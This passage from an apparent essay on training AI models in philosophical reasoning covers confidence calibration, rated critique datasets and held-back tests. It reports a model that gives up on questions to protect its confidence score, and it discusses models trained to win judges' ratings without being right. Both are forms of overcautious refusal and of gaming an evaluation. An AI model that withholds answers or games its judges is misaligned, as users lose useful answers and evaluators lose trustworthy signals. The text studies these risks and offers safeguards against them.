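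*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a similar case in practice, where a small model gave up on a question in six of eight attempts instead of making an educated guess. The example was hand-picked, but it shows a model giving worse answers to protect its confidence score.

### How far the analogy reaches

These experiments support the payoff model's main prediction, that the effect of penalising error depends on how the scoring treats silence and content. Different rewards produced refusals, short answers, platitudes, padding and the selective caution one would want from a careful philosopher.

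The analogy with philosophy is weaker in other respects. A checker can look up where someone was born but not what knowledge is. The models in these experiments had already learned many of the answers, so training could improve them by changing which claims they made. A model trained on definitions might not have learned the right one to begin with. The remedy of rewarding correct answers also requires someone to know which answers are correct, and a search for counterexamples can't establish that.

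A habit of refusing to answer does not amount to scepticism. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, half of the training questions came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test questions, the model no longer recognised any of the unanswerable ones. It had learned to follow the instruction rather than to be cautious in general. A model that learned to withhold definitions in one kind of exercise might still offer them freely elsewhere.

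### Grading the objections

Grading the quality of each objection is one way to improve on a refutational signal. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other fields. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. The experts also rated correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality.

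One position in the collection is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it isn't a moral claim. Three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored that one between 0.95 and 1.

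Ratings like these could discourage people or models from submitting every strange story they can think of. A generic complaint that a position is unjustified adds nothing to a critique's strength score, and false statements lower its correctness score. In the Counterexample Game, a good judge using these ratings could have rejected the objection about rural neighbours before anyone repaired the definition.

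Cooper and colleagues chose to rate arguments because people find it easier to agree about them than about conclusions. To test this, several raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained, one of them about how convincing an imagined case was. By then the raters knew one another's reasons, and a different group might have agreed less. The result is still encouraging for philosophy, where people can accept that an objection is serious and still disagree about the thesis.

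However, the ratings do not grade positive theses. A position that has met only weak objections has merely survived them. The scale would also favor an empty definition. On this scale, strength multiplied by centrality is the fraction by which a critique should lower the confidence of someone who had accepted the position. "Knowledge is whatever meets the conditions for knowledge" is certainly true, so the complaint that it explains nothing should not lower anyone's confidence in it. Taken literally, the scale would give the best objection to this definition a score near zero. Judging theses would require separate ratings for what a definition explains and how well it connects with other things we know, and experts would have to show that they can agree on those ratings too.

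### Tests and targets

Even a good rating system can become unreliable if developers train a model to maximise its ratings. Careful people have found incompatible philosophies highly plausible, so a model trained to produce whatever its judges find plausible could satisfy them without being right. Developers could instead train the model in some other way and use counterexamples and ratings only afterwards, to detect mistakes. Passing would then be stronger evidence that the model is right, just as a new case tests an analysis better than a case the analysis was revised to fit.

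Researchers who study factual accuracy already do some of this. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if their model's score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10 per cent, but they did not use those scores as rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used one model to judge relevance during training and a stronger one to judge the final answers. Using a second judge might have revealed whether the trained model had merely learned to write answers that the first rated highly. But two judges can share a bias, as the preference for long answers suggests.

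Developers can also unintentionally select models for passing a test. Suppose a model with a mistaken philosophical method has a 10 per cent chance of passing a set of held-back counterexamples. If developers discard each model that fails and train another, the chance that at least one of 20 mistaken models passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. To account for this, developers would have to count the failures or reserve some cases for a single use.

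Developers who take this approach also need something else to train models on. One suggestion is to reward models for success at tasks where good philosophical reasoning is useful, and hope that they learn to reason well. Developers would need an independent reason to expect that they will, because a model could succeed at such tasks without reasoning well. Passing the held-back cases would strengthen that reason but not replace it.
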